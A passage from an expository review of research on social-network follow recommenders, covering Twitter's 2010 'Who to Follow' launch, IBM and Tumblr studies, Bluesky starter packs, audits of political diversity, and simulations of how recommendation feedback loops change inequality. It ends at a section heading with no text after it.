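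The lemma assumes that $g$ is positive and concave, meaning that each additional follower adds no more to an account's daily gains than the one before. The average gain per existing follower, $g(x)/x$, is then always higher than the gain from one more follower, $g'(x)$. Each new follower therefore lowers this average, which is the account's growth rate.

Su and colleagues misstate the lemma when they introduce it by saying that popular users "would have higher growth rates than less popular ones". The proof is about the relative boost, and their measurements show that the most popular accounts still had the lowest growth rates after the launch.

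It is less certain why popular accounts grew slowly in the first place. Part of the reason may be that their followers' audiences overlapped so much that each new follower exposed the account to relatively few new people. An account with 1,000 followers had about 1,000 distinct followers of followers per follower, while an account with a million followers had only about ten.

### Did the gap between large and small accounts widen?

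A larger share of new links doesn't necessarily mean a larger share of all followers. Suppose a site has one account with a million followers and 1,000 accounts with 1,000 each, so the large account has half of all followers. Without a recommender, the large account gains 1,000 followers a day and the small ones gain 3,000 between them, so the large account gets 25% of new links. With the recommender from the table, the daily gains become 1,500 and 3,500, and the large account's share of new links rises to 30%. Its share of all followers still falls, because 30% is less than the half it already has. Su and colleagues found a similar rise in the share of new links going to accounts with more than 10,000 followers, from 25% to 29%.

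If these growth rates lasted for 100 days, the large account's share of all followers would fall from 50% to about 45%, with or without the recommender. The recommender would give every account about 5% more followers, which wouldn't change their relative sizes but would widen the large account's lead in absolute numbers.

The real gains seem to have been roughly like this. A 15% boost to growth of 0.3% a day adds 0.045 percentage points, and a 50% boost to growth of 0.1% a day adds 0.05 percentage points. The match is approximate because the figures come from slightly different groups and periods. But it suggests that in its first few weeks the recommender did little to change the relative sizes of moderately popular and very popular accounts, compared with what would have happened without it.

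The example leaves out newcomers. An account with no followers gets nothing from a recommender that gives everyone the same percentage.

### Users were more willing to follow famous accounts

The example also assumes that users accept all suggestions equally often. But in October 2015, the most popular accounts had more than three times the average follow-through rate, which is the share of suggestions that lead someone to click "Follow" straight away.

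Su and colleagues suggest that people may value what they recognise. Twitter may also have made better suggestions of popular accounts because it had more data on them. The panel could have contributed too, since it named contacts who already followed the suggested account, and a popular account is likely to have more such contacts.

In 2015, suggestions per follower differed by no more than a factor of two between groups, so the most popular accounts must have received at least half the average number per follower. With a follow-through rate three times the average, they would have gained at least 1.5 times as many followers through the panel, relative to their size, as accounts did overall. Over time, this more than proportional growth could widen the relative gap between accounts.

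But people are more likely to come across a famous account without a recommendation, so more of its clicks probably replaced follows that would have happened anyway. This could explain why the net gains in 2010 look roughly proportional even though the clicks in 2015 were not. Twitter's users and algorithm had also changed by then.

### How much one launch can show

The sudden jump makes it hard to doubt that the recommender increased the number of follows, but it is much less clear how long the effect lasted. Some people probably followed accounts in August 2010 that they would otherwise have found in October, and a new feature may attract unusual attention in its first month. Su and colleagues accept that they measured only a local effect, on the people who used Twitter at that time. They also had to assume that July's pattern would have continued through August without the recommender.

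Zhang and colleagues object more broadly that both experiments and before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because a social network keeps changing on its own and those changes interact with the recommendations. Four weeks is too short to capture much of this interaction.

The link data have gaps too. Twitter's records kept only the last time a user followed or unfollowed an account, so Su and colleagues reconstructed the earlier network from the links that still existed on 7 August 2011. Links that users had dropped by then are missing, and links that they had dropped and later restored have the later date. This probably matters little for the overall pattern, and it usefully excludes follows that people quickly regretted. But if users were quicker to drop recommended accounts than others, the immediate effect of the launch was larger than it appears in the figures.

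Using suggestions from 2015 is a bigger problem, but mainly for explaining the follower gains. The gains themselves come from 2010, so they don't depend on the 2015 suggestions. Su and colleagues think Twitter was deliberately reducing the weight of popular accounts by 2015, but there is no record of whether it did so at the launch. If it didn't, popular accounts may have received more suggestions per follower in 2010 than in 2015, and their slow earlier growth would explain less of their gain.

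The group averages also hide differences between accounts. Su and colleagues added up the gains of everyone in a group, so a few celebrities could account for much of the increase among the most popular accounts. They also left out accounts that had no followers or were less than 30 days old, so the results don't show what happened to most newcomers.

Twitter has changed a great deal since then. The 2022 audit by Duskin and colleagues used only 20 automated accounts, too few to show which accounts were gaining followers across the platform.

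### Four recommenders side by side at IBM

An experiment at IBM avoided some of these problems by comparing different recommenders at the same time. Daly, Geyer and Millen (2010), in *The network effects of recommending social connections*, studied SocialBlue, the company's internal social network. They divided users into groups of about 600, and each group saw suggestions from only one of four algorithms:

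- Friend-of-friend search ranked people by the number of friends they shared with the user.
- Content matching compared the words in people's profiles, posts and tags.
- Content plus link did the same but also took into account short chains of connections between the two people.
- SONAR used evidence of working relationships from other company systems.

The friend-of-friend algorithm favoured well-connected people the most. Content matching didn't favour them and often suggested people with few or no connections. The links people made through friend-of-friend suggestions formed a network with fewer members and more connections per member than those they made through content matching. This is probably partly because friend-of-friend search can't reach people who have no connections.

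Sanz-Cruzado and Castells (2018), in *Enhancing Structural Diversity in Social Networks by Recommending Weak Ties*, describe this study as one of the first to look at how recommendations change a whole network. They note that the algorithms also differed in how many triangles they closed and how they affected betweenness, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others.

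The IBM results support the Twitter findings in one respect. All four groups used the same site in the same period, so outside events can't easily explain why one algorithm favoured well-connected people more than another. But Daly and colleagues did not investigate why the friend-of-friend algorithm had this effect. The number of contacts also varies much less among colleagues at one company than among Twitter users, so the IBM results are a poor guide to the size of the effect on a public platform.

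### Would people have chosen popular accounts anyway?

Su and colleagues doubt that Twitter should have designed its recommender to copy the network's earlier growth. Users accepted suggestions of popular accounts so readily that they may prefer them, and if so, recommending those accounts less often would make the suggestions worse. The likely alternative, generic lists of whom to follow, might also have concentrated attention even more.

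The IBM work gives some reason to question the argument from preference. In an earlier survey there of the same four algorithms, people chose to connect with 59.7% of SONAR's suggestions, compared with 47.7% of those from friend-of-friend search, the algorithm that most favoured well-connected people. But content matching, which had no bias towards them, did worst, at 30.5%. The main factor seems to have been whether people already knew the person suggested, and that may matter less on Twitter, where many people follow strangers.

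The argument about lists is harder to test. Popular accounts' share of new links rose when Twitter introduced personalised suggestions. If newcomers in July 2010 were still browsing Twitter's fixed list of popular accounts, the figures from before the launch already include the list's effect, so the rise is evidence against the argument. That evidence is weak, because established users may have ignored the list.

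Bluesky's starter packs are a better test because people, not algorithms, choose the accounts in them. Balduf and colleagues found that users had created 335,416 packs by the end of 2024. Packs produced about a fifth of the network's follows, all of which went to the 6.25% of users who belonged to at least one pack. The top 20% of packs produced 97% of these follows, and a single pack of "pro-democracy accounts" produced seven million.

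Balduf and colleagues estimated what members gained by matching them with users who were in no pack but had accounts of similar age and similar numbers of followers, posts and likes. They also allowed for how large Bluesky was at the time. Members gained 39% more new followers than their matches in the first week after joining a pack, and 85% more by the fourth. People who created packs gained 117% more, but almost all of them had included themselves. The 236 creators who left themselves out gained 22% more followers than similar users.

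These estimates depend on how good the matches are. Balduf and colleagues calculated that members would still show some benefit even if unmeasured differences made one user in a matched pair three times as likely as the other to be in a pack. But a well-known journalist who has just arrived from Twitter may look like any other newcomer in the data, yet be far more likely both to be in packs and to gain followers without them. So the true effect could be much smaller than 85%.

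Accounts in many packs were already more popular than others before Bluesky introduced packs, and the gap in follower numbers widened afterwards. Balduf and colleagues see this as a case of the rich getting richer. The result is consistent with that, but the gap would also widen if every account grew by the same percentage. The study also grouped accounts by how many packs they were in at the end of 2024, so some may have become popular for other reasons and been added to more packs as a result.

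Packs probably limit the advantage of famous accounts in one way, because someone who clicks "follow all" follows every member they don't already follow, famous or obscure. On Twitter, users chose from the suggestions one at a time, and they chose famous accounts more often. Balduf and colleagues expect that people who pick individual accounts from a pack also favour popular ones, but their method detects only bulk follows. The limit also doesn't apply to who gets into a pack, and some creators asked for money in return for a place.

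Starter packs therefore support part of Su and colleagues' argument. Removing the algorithm doesn't remove the advantage of already popular accounts, because people who make lists favour them too. But nobody has compared packs with an algorithmic recommender on the same network, so we can't tell from the Bluesky figures which concentrates attention more. Packs also differ from the generic lists Su and colleagues had in mind, since many serve particular communities, such as artists, journalists and academics.

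Besides using lists or an algorithm, a site can let newcomers copy their connections from another network. *Who Belongs Together?* cites earlier research on Pinterest and Last.fm in which connections copied from Facebook helped newcomers settle in, although active users later formed new connections on the site itself. Copying would favour people who already had many Facebook friends, but Facebook's limit of 5,000 friends would keep that advantage far smaller than the one celebrities had on Twitter.

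## Do recommendations make people's networks less diverse?

The answer depends on the kind of diversity. On Tumblr, users who started out alike made more varied choices when they followed suggestions than when they found blogs themselves. On Twitter, automated accounts that followed only suggestions ended up with contacts from fewer separate circles than accounts that followed people their contacts had retweeted. However, the contacts of the suggestion-only accounts were more politically mixed. These results are less certain than the finding that recommendations favour popular accounts, and the political result comes from only 20 automated accounts.

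### Do different users end up with the same contacts?

Aiello and Barbieri studied this with matching, which compares people who received a treatment with similar people who didn't. They grouped Tumblr users who had registered less than 30 days apart and whose first $k$ follows were the same blogs in the same order, with $k$ ranging from one to five. They split each group by whether a user's next follow came from a recommendation or was spontaneous, then compared how varied the two sets of choices were across about 25,000 groups.

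Their measure of variety was *normalised entropy*. If $N$ users each follow one more blog, and $p(x)$ is the share of them who choose blog $x$, then

$$\widehat{H} = -\frac{\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)}{\log_2 N}$$

The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign, without which no score could be above zero. Suppose Ana and three other users have the same contacts so far, and each follows one more account:

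| Next accounts followed by the four users | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| Eve, Eve, Eve, Eve | 0 |
| Eve, Eve, Eve, Finn | 0.41 |
| Eve, Eve, Finn, Finn | 0.50 |
| Eve, Eve, Finn, Gia | 0.75 |
| Eve, Finn, Gia, Hal | 1 |

In the third row, for example, each account has a share of one half, so the sum is −1. Dividing by $\log_2 4 = 2$ and changing the sign gives 0.5.

On Tumblr, the recommended choices were more varied than the spontaneous ones at every value of $k$. Both became less varied as $k$ rose, which makes sense because people who share more contacts are more likely to choose the same next one.

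The result also held for the contact after next, for different minimum group sizes, and when the researchers reduced the larger set of users to the size of the smaller one. The last check matters because normalised entropy doesn't fully correct for size. Four users split evenly between two accounts score 0.5, while eight users split the same way score 0.33. Without the check, spontaneous choices might have looked less varied just because more users made them.

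Aiello and Barbieri attribute the difference to the recommendations, because the users in each group started from almost identical positions. But users were not randomly assigned to follow suggestions. People who follow the same five blogs can still differ in age, interests and friends, and these differences may affect both whether they use the panel and whom they follow next.

Strangers are unlikely to follow the same five blogs in the same order by chance, so many of the users with the same contacts probably used a common source, such as a list of blogs on a topic they picked when they joined. Users who carried on down such a list would all follow the same sixth blog. Unless Tumblr's log treated the list as a recommendation, the study would count those follows as spontaneous. It would then partly be comparing a fixed list with a changing panel, which is weak evidence of what people would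 choose for themselves.

Aiello and Barbieri suggest two explanations. One is that Tumblr reshuffled its suggestions, so users saw different blogs even if the underlying list was the same for everyone. If the list has 20 blogs and each of four users follows one at random, they would choose four different blogs 73% of the time. That gives the maximum score, even though the recommender treated them all alike.

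Reshuffling is especially plausible for friend-of-friend suggestions. Users who follow exactly the same blogs also have the same friends of friends, so a search at any one moment would find the same candidates for all of them. Yet recommended choices remained more varied when the researchers looked only at blogs that shared a contact with the user. Much of that variety must have come from reshuffling, changes in the network over time or the users' own tastes, rather than from the search itself.

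The other explanation is that the recommender showed people a wider range of blogs than they would have found by browsing or searching. This is also plausible, because people who read the same five blogs see the same reposts and may discover the same sixth blog through them. If reshuffling was responsible instead, a site that shows everyone a fixed list probably wouldn't get the same benefit.

The experiment also covers only the start of a user's network. The average Tumblr user in the sample followed 58 blogs, but the experiment included none after the seventh.

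A bigger problem is that the experiment compared users only within matched groups, although the paper's abstract describes the result as "global diversity". Suppose a site has ten clubs of four members, and without recommendations every member would next follow their own club's account. The normalised entropy is 0 within each club but 0.62 across all 40 members, because they follow ten different accounts. If a recommender instead leads half of each club to follow celebrity A and the other half to follow celebrity B, the entropy within each club rises to 0.5, while the entropy across the site falls to 0.19. Something similar could have happened on Tumblr, since recommended links went to much more popular blogs than spontaneous links did.

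More variety between users isn't obviously better, either. In their paper on the launch of "Who to Follow", Su and colleagues cite research by Kartik Hosanagar and others in which recommendations led people to similar products, giving them more in common. That may worry people concerned about conformity, but it should reassure those who fear that algorithms are splitting people into groups with little in common.

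### Do one person's contacts come from fewer circles?

A person's network is structurally diverse when their contacts come from circles with few or no links between them, such as relatives, colleagues and members of a birdwatching club. Researchers have been interested in structural diversity partly because it seemed to keep people on a site. Ugander, Backstrom and colleagues (2012) found in *Structural Diversity in Social Contagion* that it predicted how engaged Facebook users were. Huang, Tiwari and Shah studied LinkedIn's "People You May Know" in *Structural Diversity in Social Recommender Systems*. According to Sanz-Cruzado and Castells's summary of that study, more diverse suggestions were less accurate but were associated with higher engagement.

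Correlations like these don't show that diverse contacts make people more engaged. Young people, for example, might have more varied contacts and also use a site more, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. So Jessica Su, who led the study of how "Who to Follow" changed Twitter in 2010, also led a randomised experiment on Twitter with a sample of 4.2 million people who joined in 2016.

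New users first saw suggestions based on topics they had chosen. Twitter then offered to import their phone and email contacts, and showed them a second page of suggestions that focused on people they might know. Su and colleagues changed only the second page. Twitter's algorithm produced dozens of candidates for each user, and the researchers sorted these into clusters of accounts with similar followers. They measured the similarity of accounts $v$ and $w$ by

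$$\mathrm{sim}(v,w) = \frac{|F_v \cap F_w|}{\sqrt{|F_v|\,|F_w|}}$$

where $F_v$ and $F_w$ are the sets of accounts that follow them. If one account has 100 followers, another has 400, and 20 people follow both, their similarity is 20/200, or 0.1. Twitter's system could supply this score only for each account's 40 closest matches, so the researchers counted all other pairs as zero. The lower the average similarity among a user's contacts, the more diverse they are.

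The researchers then randomly assigned users to one of four groups, which differed in the 20 accounts at the top of the page:

| Group | Accounts at the top of the page |
|---|---|
| High similarity | 20 from the largest cluster |
| Medium similarity | 10 from each of the two largest clusters |
| Low similarity | 7 from each of the two largest clusters and 6 from the third |
| Control | Twitter's usual suggestions |

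This was possible only for users whose candidates formed at least one cluster of 20 accounts, two of ten and three of seven. About 500,000 people qualified, or 12% of the sample. For users with few known contacts on Twitter, most candidates usually belonged to a single large cluster, a sign that suggestions for newcomers can be narrow however the site ranks them.

About 2% of eligible users followed exactly the 20 accounts at the top, helped by a "follow all" button. Among these users, the average similarity of contacts was 0.084 in the high-similarity group and 0.051 in the low-similarity group, and the gap lasted. The groups differed little among people who ended up following 30 accounts, because they had combined the promoted accounts with others. A recommender can therefore change how varied a person's contacts are, but following a few other accounts can weaken the effect.

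The more varied contacts made no detectable difference to whether people kept using Twitter. Su and colleagues compared the share of "follow all" users in each group who visited the site between 90 and 120 days after joining. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the high- and low-similarity groups ran from about 4% of the average rate in one direction to 7% in the other. This rules out a large effect among these users but not a small one. The groups also did not differ significantly in how many tweets they posted or liked in their first 30 days.

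Outside the experiment, new users with more diverse contacts were more likely to stay on Twitter, as the earlier research would predict. But the relationship was much weaker among people who would have qualified for the experiment, so much of the correlation seems to come from other differences between people who have diverse contacts and people who don't.

People who click "follow all" are unusual, and they made that choice after seeing the suggestions, so the groups might not have been fully comparable. This is probably a minor problem, because between 1.8% and 2.1% of each group followed all 20, and these users had similar devices, countries and languages across groups.

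Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, which is its main limitation for judging how recommenders affect diversity. The experiment shows that different suggestions can produce different networks, but not whether "Who to Follow" made networks more or less diverse than they would have been without it. Engagement is also a narrow measure of the benefits, because someone might hear about a job or a new idea through more varied contacts without visiting the site more often.

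The Tumblr data are closer to a comparison with no recommender. Recommended contacts there were much less likely than spontaneous ones to start a separate piece of a user's ego-network. Ego-networks still didn't merge into a single piece as they grew. On both Tumblr and Flickr, once an ego-network had 200 members, its largest piece held about 80% of them on average.

The audit of "Who to Follow" by Duskin and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its 20 automated accounts started from ten candidates for the US Senate, five Democrats and five Republicans. For each candidate, one account followed Twitter's suggestions and the other followed accounts its contacts had recently retweeted, picked at random with more weight given to those retweeted often. Each account stopped once it followed as many people as a typical real follower of its candidate, which took three to eight weeks.

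| Starting candidate and method | Separate pieces (average) | Density (average) | Reciprocity (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat, suggestions | 14.0 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Democrat, retweets | 25.8 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Republican, suggestions | 17.8 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Republican, retweets | 31.2 | 0.13 | 0.61 |

Density is the share of possible links among an account's contacts that exist, and reciprocity is the share of links that go both ways. The accounts that followed suggestions had contacts who were more closely linked and formed just over half as many separate groups.

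Duskin and colleagues didn't have enough data to calculate these figures for real users, so it is unclear which method is closer to normal behaviour. People often retweet news organisations and public figures who don't follow one another, so following retweeted accounts may produce networks with unusually few connections between accounts.

### Do account suggestions create political echo chambers?

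The accounts that followed Twitter's suggestions had dense, reciprocal networks, but they had fewer contacts on their candidate's side of politics than the accounts that followed retweets. Researchers often treat such networks as a sign of an echo chamber, in which people mostly hear their own views repeated.

| Average share of contacts on the candidate's side | Democratic candidates | Republican candidates |
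|---|---|---|
| Automated accounts that followed suggestions | 41% | 20% |
| Automated accounts that followed retweets | 51% | 79% |
| Real followers of the same candidates | 47% | 43% |

The gap between 20% and 79% exaggerates the recommender's effect, because choosing at random from retweeted accounts is a crude imitation of how people choose contacts. In the 2022 campaign, this method led Republican accounts deep into partisan networks.

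The 928 real followers are a better baseline. Compared with them, suggestions cut the share of contacts on the candidate's side from 43% to 20% for Republicans and from 47% to 41% for Democrats. Even this comparison is imperfect, because many of the real followers had probably accepted some of Twitter's suggestions. They also had more opportunity to show Twitter what they liked, whereas the automated accounts started with a single follow, chose no topics, and never posted or liked anything. A real Republican who often liked conservative posts might have received more suggestions to follow conservatives.

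The lower percentages don't mean the other contacts were political opponents, because contacts could also be classed as neutral. Duskin and colleagues classed a contact as left- or right-leaning if at least 80% of its election-related retweets of influential partisan accounts went to one side. They classed everyone else as neutral, including people who never retweeted political content. When they checked a sample of neutral accounts, most tweets were apolitical or non-partisan.

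Their index of cross-party ties doesn't solve this problem. It subtracts the share of ties within a party from the share of ties outside it. For five of the six groups, the published values match a calculation that counts every contact who isn't on the candidate's side, including neutral accounts, as outside the party. For Republican accounts that followed suggestions, for example, 80% minus 20% gives about 0.6, and the published figure is 0.61. An account could therefore score highly by following footballers and cooks, even with no contacts from the other party.

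Some suggestions did cross party lines. Two of the accounts that started with a Republican ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning accounts. But a later study of the same automated accounts, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025), suggests that many of the networks were simply less political. It analysed the feeds of 18 of these accounts. About 15% of the posts concerned the election when an account's contacts were neutral on average, compared with 28% when they leaned left and 31% when they leaned right.

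The 2022 audit also measured what share of posts by each account's contacts related to false or misleading claims about the election. In election week, the share was 0.21% for Republican accounts that followed suggestions, 0.74% for those that followed retweets and 0.62% for real followers. All three Democratic figures were about 0.1% or lower. This fits the idea that suggestions led Republican accounts to contacts who were less political and so would have posted less about the election overall.

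The sample is very small. Each group started with five automated accounts, and one was left with four after Twitter suspended an account. Together they followed 7,693 different accounts, but these aren't independent observations, because each new suggestion depended on whom the automated account already followed. Duskin and colleagues think random early choices may explain some of the odder results, such as the Republican accounts with mostly left-leaning contacts.

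The audit describes Twitter in late 2022, before major changes to the platform. Duskin and colleagues say changes to Twitter's data access have since made the study impossible to repeat.

### How the findings fit together

These findings are compatible because users can choose different accounts from one another while each stays within one close-knit circle, whose members may or may not vote the same way.

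Favouring popular accounts can make people's networks less divided by party, because it sends everyone to the same famous accounts. This seems to have happened in Twitter's main feed. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) studied feeds that other researchers had collected from American users in February 2023. They compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with a chronological feed for each of 188 left-leaning users and 188 similar right-leaning users.

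| | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Different accounts shown | 22,900 | 11,800 |
| Users who saw Elon Musk's account | 25% | 48% |
| Concentration on a few accounts (0 to 1) | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Sorting by party | 0.15 | 0.06 |

Values in the last row are higher when users who see the same accounts tend to be on the same political side. The algorithmic feed was less sorted by party but more concentrated on a few accounts, which appeared in the feeds of people on both sides.

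Popularity bias may also partly explain why the accounts that followed suggestions in the 2022 audit had less partisan networks than those that followed retweets. Their contacts were much more popular. The contacts' median follower count averaged about 396,000 against 22,000 for accounts that started with a Democrat, and 232,000 against 29,000 for those that started with a Republican. But popularity can't be the whole explanation, because real followers of the same candidates had contacts who were about as popular as the suggested ones, and the Republicans among them still had more partisan networks.

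### Why feeds matter too

Many of the newer experiments on political diversity concern the feed, which outside researchers can record without a platform's help. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes large social networks as "walled gardens" where outsiders have little ability to change features such as recommendations. It is therefore hard for outsiders to repeat an experiment like the structural diversity one, which researchers ran with Twitter.

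The feed studies are still relevant because much of what people see depends on whom they follow. Duskin and colleagues (2025) measured the average political position of the people whose posts appeared in an account's feed, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Having right-leaning instead of left-leaning contacts moved this average by 1.54, while switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved it by only 0.12. *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (2026) found that 74.5% of 173 million interactions were with posts that reached users through accounts they already followed, directly or as reposts.

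Feeds also affect whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic one followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Switching did not significantly change how many followed liberal accounts.

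This seems to conflict with the 2022 audit, in which suggestions made Republican accounts' networks less conservative. But the audit tested a different feature, mostly before Musk changed the platform, using automated accounts that never reacted to posts. The feed experiment measured what real people did after an algorithm showed them posts they found engaging.

People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm can still influence people after they stop using it, because they keep following the accounts it led them to. Follows like these would count as spontaneous under the rule Aiello and Barbieri used on Tumblr, because no suggestion panel was involved.

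## What happens when recommendations reshape the network they learn from?

Recommended links become part of the network, so they affect whom the site suggests next and whom people find on their own. In most simulations, this feedback loop eventually makes popularity more unequal. How quickly that happens, and whether inequality falls first, depends on what the researchers assume about how people join, accept suggestions and drop contacts.

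### How the loop works

A site searches the network for accounts to recommend and shows each user a few of them. Each recommendation a user accepts adds a link. The next search includes these new links, so more paths lead to the accounts that gained followers. If the recommender learns from data, it also trains on the new links.

The loop can preserve the ratio between two accounts' follower counts or increase it, depending on how strongly recommendations favour the larger account. Suppose one account has 10,000 followers and another has 5,000, and users accept suggestions of both equally often. If the site suggests them in proportion to their followers, the larger account gains two followers for every one the smaller gains, so it stays twice as large. If the site instead ranks candidates by common neighbours and suggests the larger account six times as often, then after another 7,000 follows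 the accounts would have 16,000 and 6,000 followers. The larger account would then be 2.7 times the size of the smaller and have an even bigger advantage in the next ranking.

Even when accounts are suggested in proportion to their follower counts, a lead gained early by chance can last. If two new accounts have one follower each, whichever gains the next follower has two of the three, and so a two-thirds chance of gaining the one after that.

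### Why ordinary tests can mislead

A platform that uses recommendations can't observe how its network would have grown without them. A before-and-after comparison therefore counts changes that would have happened anyway as effects of the recommender. Zhang and colleagues measured this error by simulating the same network with and without a recommender. One of their measures was clustering, which is how often two contacts of the same account are linked to each other. For friend-of-friend suggestions, the before-and-after estimate was roughly twice the true effect. For a recommender based on embeddings, the comparison suggested that the recommender had reduced clustering, when clustering was actually higher than it would have been without the recommender.

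A short window, like the four weeks on either side of Twitter's 2010 launch of follow recommendations, limits this error but leaves out the feedback loop's later effects.

Randomised experiments, or A/B tests, can miss the effect of recommendations on follower counts because users who get recommendations may follow people in either group. Suppose a site gives recommendations to 500 of its 1,000 users, and each of them follows two extra accounts. If those follows are spread evenly over the site, users in both groups gain one follower each on average. The experiment would show no effect on follower counts, although a full launch would give everyone two extra followers on average.

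One remedy is to assign whole clusters of closely connected users to the same arm. If 80% of the extra follows stayed within the treated clusters, treated users would gain 1.6 followers each and the others 0.4. The measured difference would be 1.2, closer to the true effect of two but still too small. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of features that add friends. Assigning clusters preserved most of the effect when the new friends were friends of friends, but not when they were random users.

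Two recommenders in the same experiment can also learn from each other's data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call this "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). They studied a large content recommender that promoted recent posts in some countries but not others. In the countries without the change, users engaged more with the promoted posts if their country shared more content with the treated countries. Training each algorithm only on its own users' data would prevent this, but would leave both with less data, which might make them perform worse.

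Kuriksha and Hung (2026), in *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes*, propose an experimental design that assigns treatments to links. Each user is in the test or control group, and a link between the two groups gets one of the two versions at random. They prove that the method can recover the effect of a full launch under certain assumptions, including that the network is sparse. But the method treats existing links, so it may not suit a recommender whose purpose is to create new links.

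Inequality is especially hard to measure this way because it is a property of the whole network. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated experiments, the Gini coefficient among treated users was too low even after a correction for links between the two groups.

### When the recommender makes every new link

Simulations avoid these problems because researchers can run the same network with different recommenders. In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021), Fabbri, Croci and colleagues started with 500,000 users and 2.8 million links from Tuenti, a Spanish social network. They treated one user's post on another's wall as a one-way link. They divided users into a majority and a minority by age, then made versions of the network with different group sizes and levels of homophily.

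In each of 20 rounds, a random fifth of users received three suggestions, all for friends of friends. The researchers compared four recommenders:

- Adamic–Adar, the weighted count of common neighbours.
- SALSA, the algorithm behind Twitter's early recommender.
- ALS, which learns embeddings from existing links.
- A random choice among all accounts two steps away.

Each user accepted about one of the three suggestions. Depending on the run, this was always the first, a random one, or a random one with better odds for accounts near the top. The site never repeated a suggestion, and links were never removed.

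The Gini coefficient of in-degree rose within both the majority and the minority, whatever their level of homophily. It rose much faster with SALSA and ALS than with Adamic–Adar or random choice. In one network with a small, homophilous minority, the top 1% of minority accounts were receiving more than 75% of that group's exposure after five rounds. Exposure under Adamic–Adar didn't become steadily more concentrated, but a fifth of users received about three-quarters of it throughout.

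The acceptance rules made little difference to how exposure was divided between the groups, but none of them took account of who the candidate was. On Twitter, users were much more likely to accept suggestions of famous accounts. Including this preference in the rules would probably have sped up the concentration.

The simulation also gives the recommender far more influence than it has on a real site. About 100,000 users added a link in each round, so the recommender created about two million links in total, enlarging the network by about 70%. Users found contacts only through recommendations, and no new users joined. The results are therefore better evidence of which recommenders concentrate attention fastest than of how unequal a platform will become.

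### When new people keep joining

Zhang and colleagues added people's own choices to the loop. Their artificial network started with 100 accounts in two equal groups and grew in three phases, which they repeated at every step:

1. *Meeting strangers.* A newcomer considers 100 random accounts and is more likely to link to similar ones.
2. *Meeting friends.* The newcomer considers 100 friends of friends and links to each with a probability of 5%.
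3. *Meeting recommendations.* While the recommender is on, every account, old or new, receives a suggestion and accepts it half the time.

One recommender picked a random account two steps away. The other favoured accounts whose embeddings had a high inner product with the user's.

The embedding recommender raised the Gini coefficient immediately and in the long run, partly because it favoured accounts with large embeddings. The friend-of-friend recommender lowered it at first. But when Zhang and colleagues turned the recommenders off, inequality rose sharply in both cases, especially after friend-of-friend suggestions. It ended up higher than in the network that had never had a recommender.

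They attribute the early fall to the friend-of-friend recommender being less biased towards popular accounts. Another likely reason is that every account received suggestions equally often and links in this model are mutual, so accepting a suggestion adds a link for the user as well as the candidate. If two accounts with 10 and 100 friends each accepted 50 suggestions, they would have 60 and 150 friends, before counting the suggestions that others accepted. The larger account would then have two and a half times as many friends as the smaller, down from ten times.

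This doesn't happen with followers, because following someone doesn't give you a follower. This difference may explain why random friend-of-friend suggestions lowered inequality at first in this simulation but slowly raised it in Fabbri and colleagues' simulation.

### Does the later rise only reflect account age?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the later rise to a difference between older and newer accounts. Accounts present while the recommender was on had time to collect many extra links. An account that received suggestions for 100 steps would accept about 50. A newcomer who arrived after the recommender stopped would make only about five links through friends of friends, plus some with strangers.

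A simple example shows that it could be enough. Suppose a site has 100 accounts with ten friends each, and a recommender gives every account 50 more. The Gini coefficient of friend counts is 0 before and after. The recommender then stops, and newcomers join and make ten friends each among themselves.

| Newcomers since the recommender stopped | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.36 |
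| 200 | 0.42 |
| 400 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.18 |

Inequality rises steeply even though the recommender never favours popular accounts over unpopular ones. It then falls as the older accounts become a small part of the site. The rise in Zhang and colleagues' simulation might also have reversed if they had run it long enough.

Another result from Zhang and colleagues supports the explanation from age. When each accepted suggestion replaced one of the user's existing links, older accounts could no longer gain links by accepting suggestions, and the later rise in inequality was smaller. But this doesn't show that age explains all of the rise. Zhang and colleagues don't report a comparison of accounts that joined at the same time, which would be a better check because any growing inequality among them couldn't come from different lengths of exposure.

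The distinction matters for judging harm. Newcomers may catch up if older accounts have more contacts only because they have been around longer, but they may not if the recommender favours accounts that are already ahead.

### Recommended links lead to spontaneous ones

Turning off a recommender doesn't undo its influence, even on people who join later. Suppose a site suggests Gia to Ben, and they become friends. After the site turns off suggestions, Ivy joins, befriends Ben and meets Gia through him. Ivy has never seen a suggestion, but she wouldn't have met Gia this way without the one Ben received.

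Zhang and colleagues call such links "mediated". In their simulation, the longer the recommender had been on, the larger the share of mediated links among those newcomers formed through friends. That share stayed roughly constant after they turned the recommender off. Mediated links also reflected the recommender's tendencies. About a third of the unmediated links formed in this phase connected people from different groups. The proportion was lower for links mediated by the embedding recommender and higher for those mediated by friend-of-friend suggestions.

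To measure how much these links mattered, the researchers ran the simulation again but stopped newcomers from finding friends through recommended links. Homophily then returned faster to the level it would have had without a recommender. The effect could be larger on real sites, because existing users there also find people through their contacts, whereas in the model only newcomers make spontaneous links.

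### Why simulations disagree

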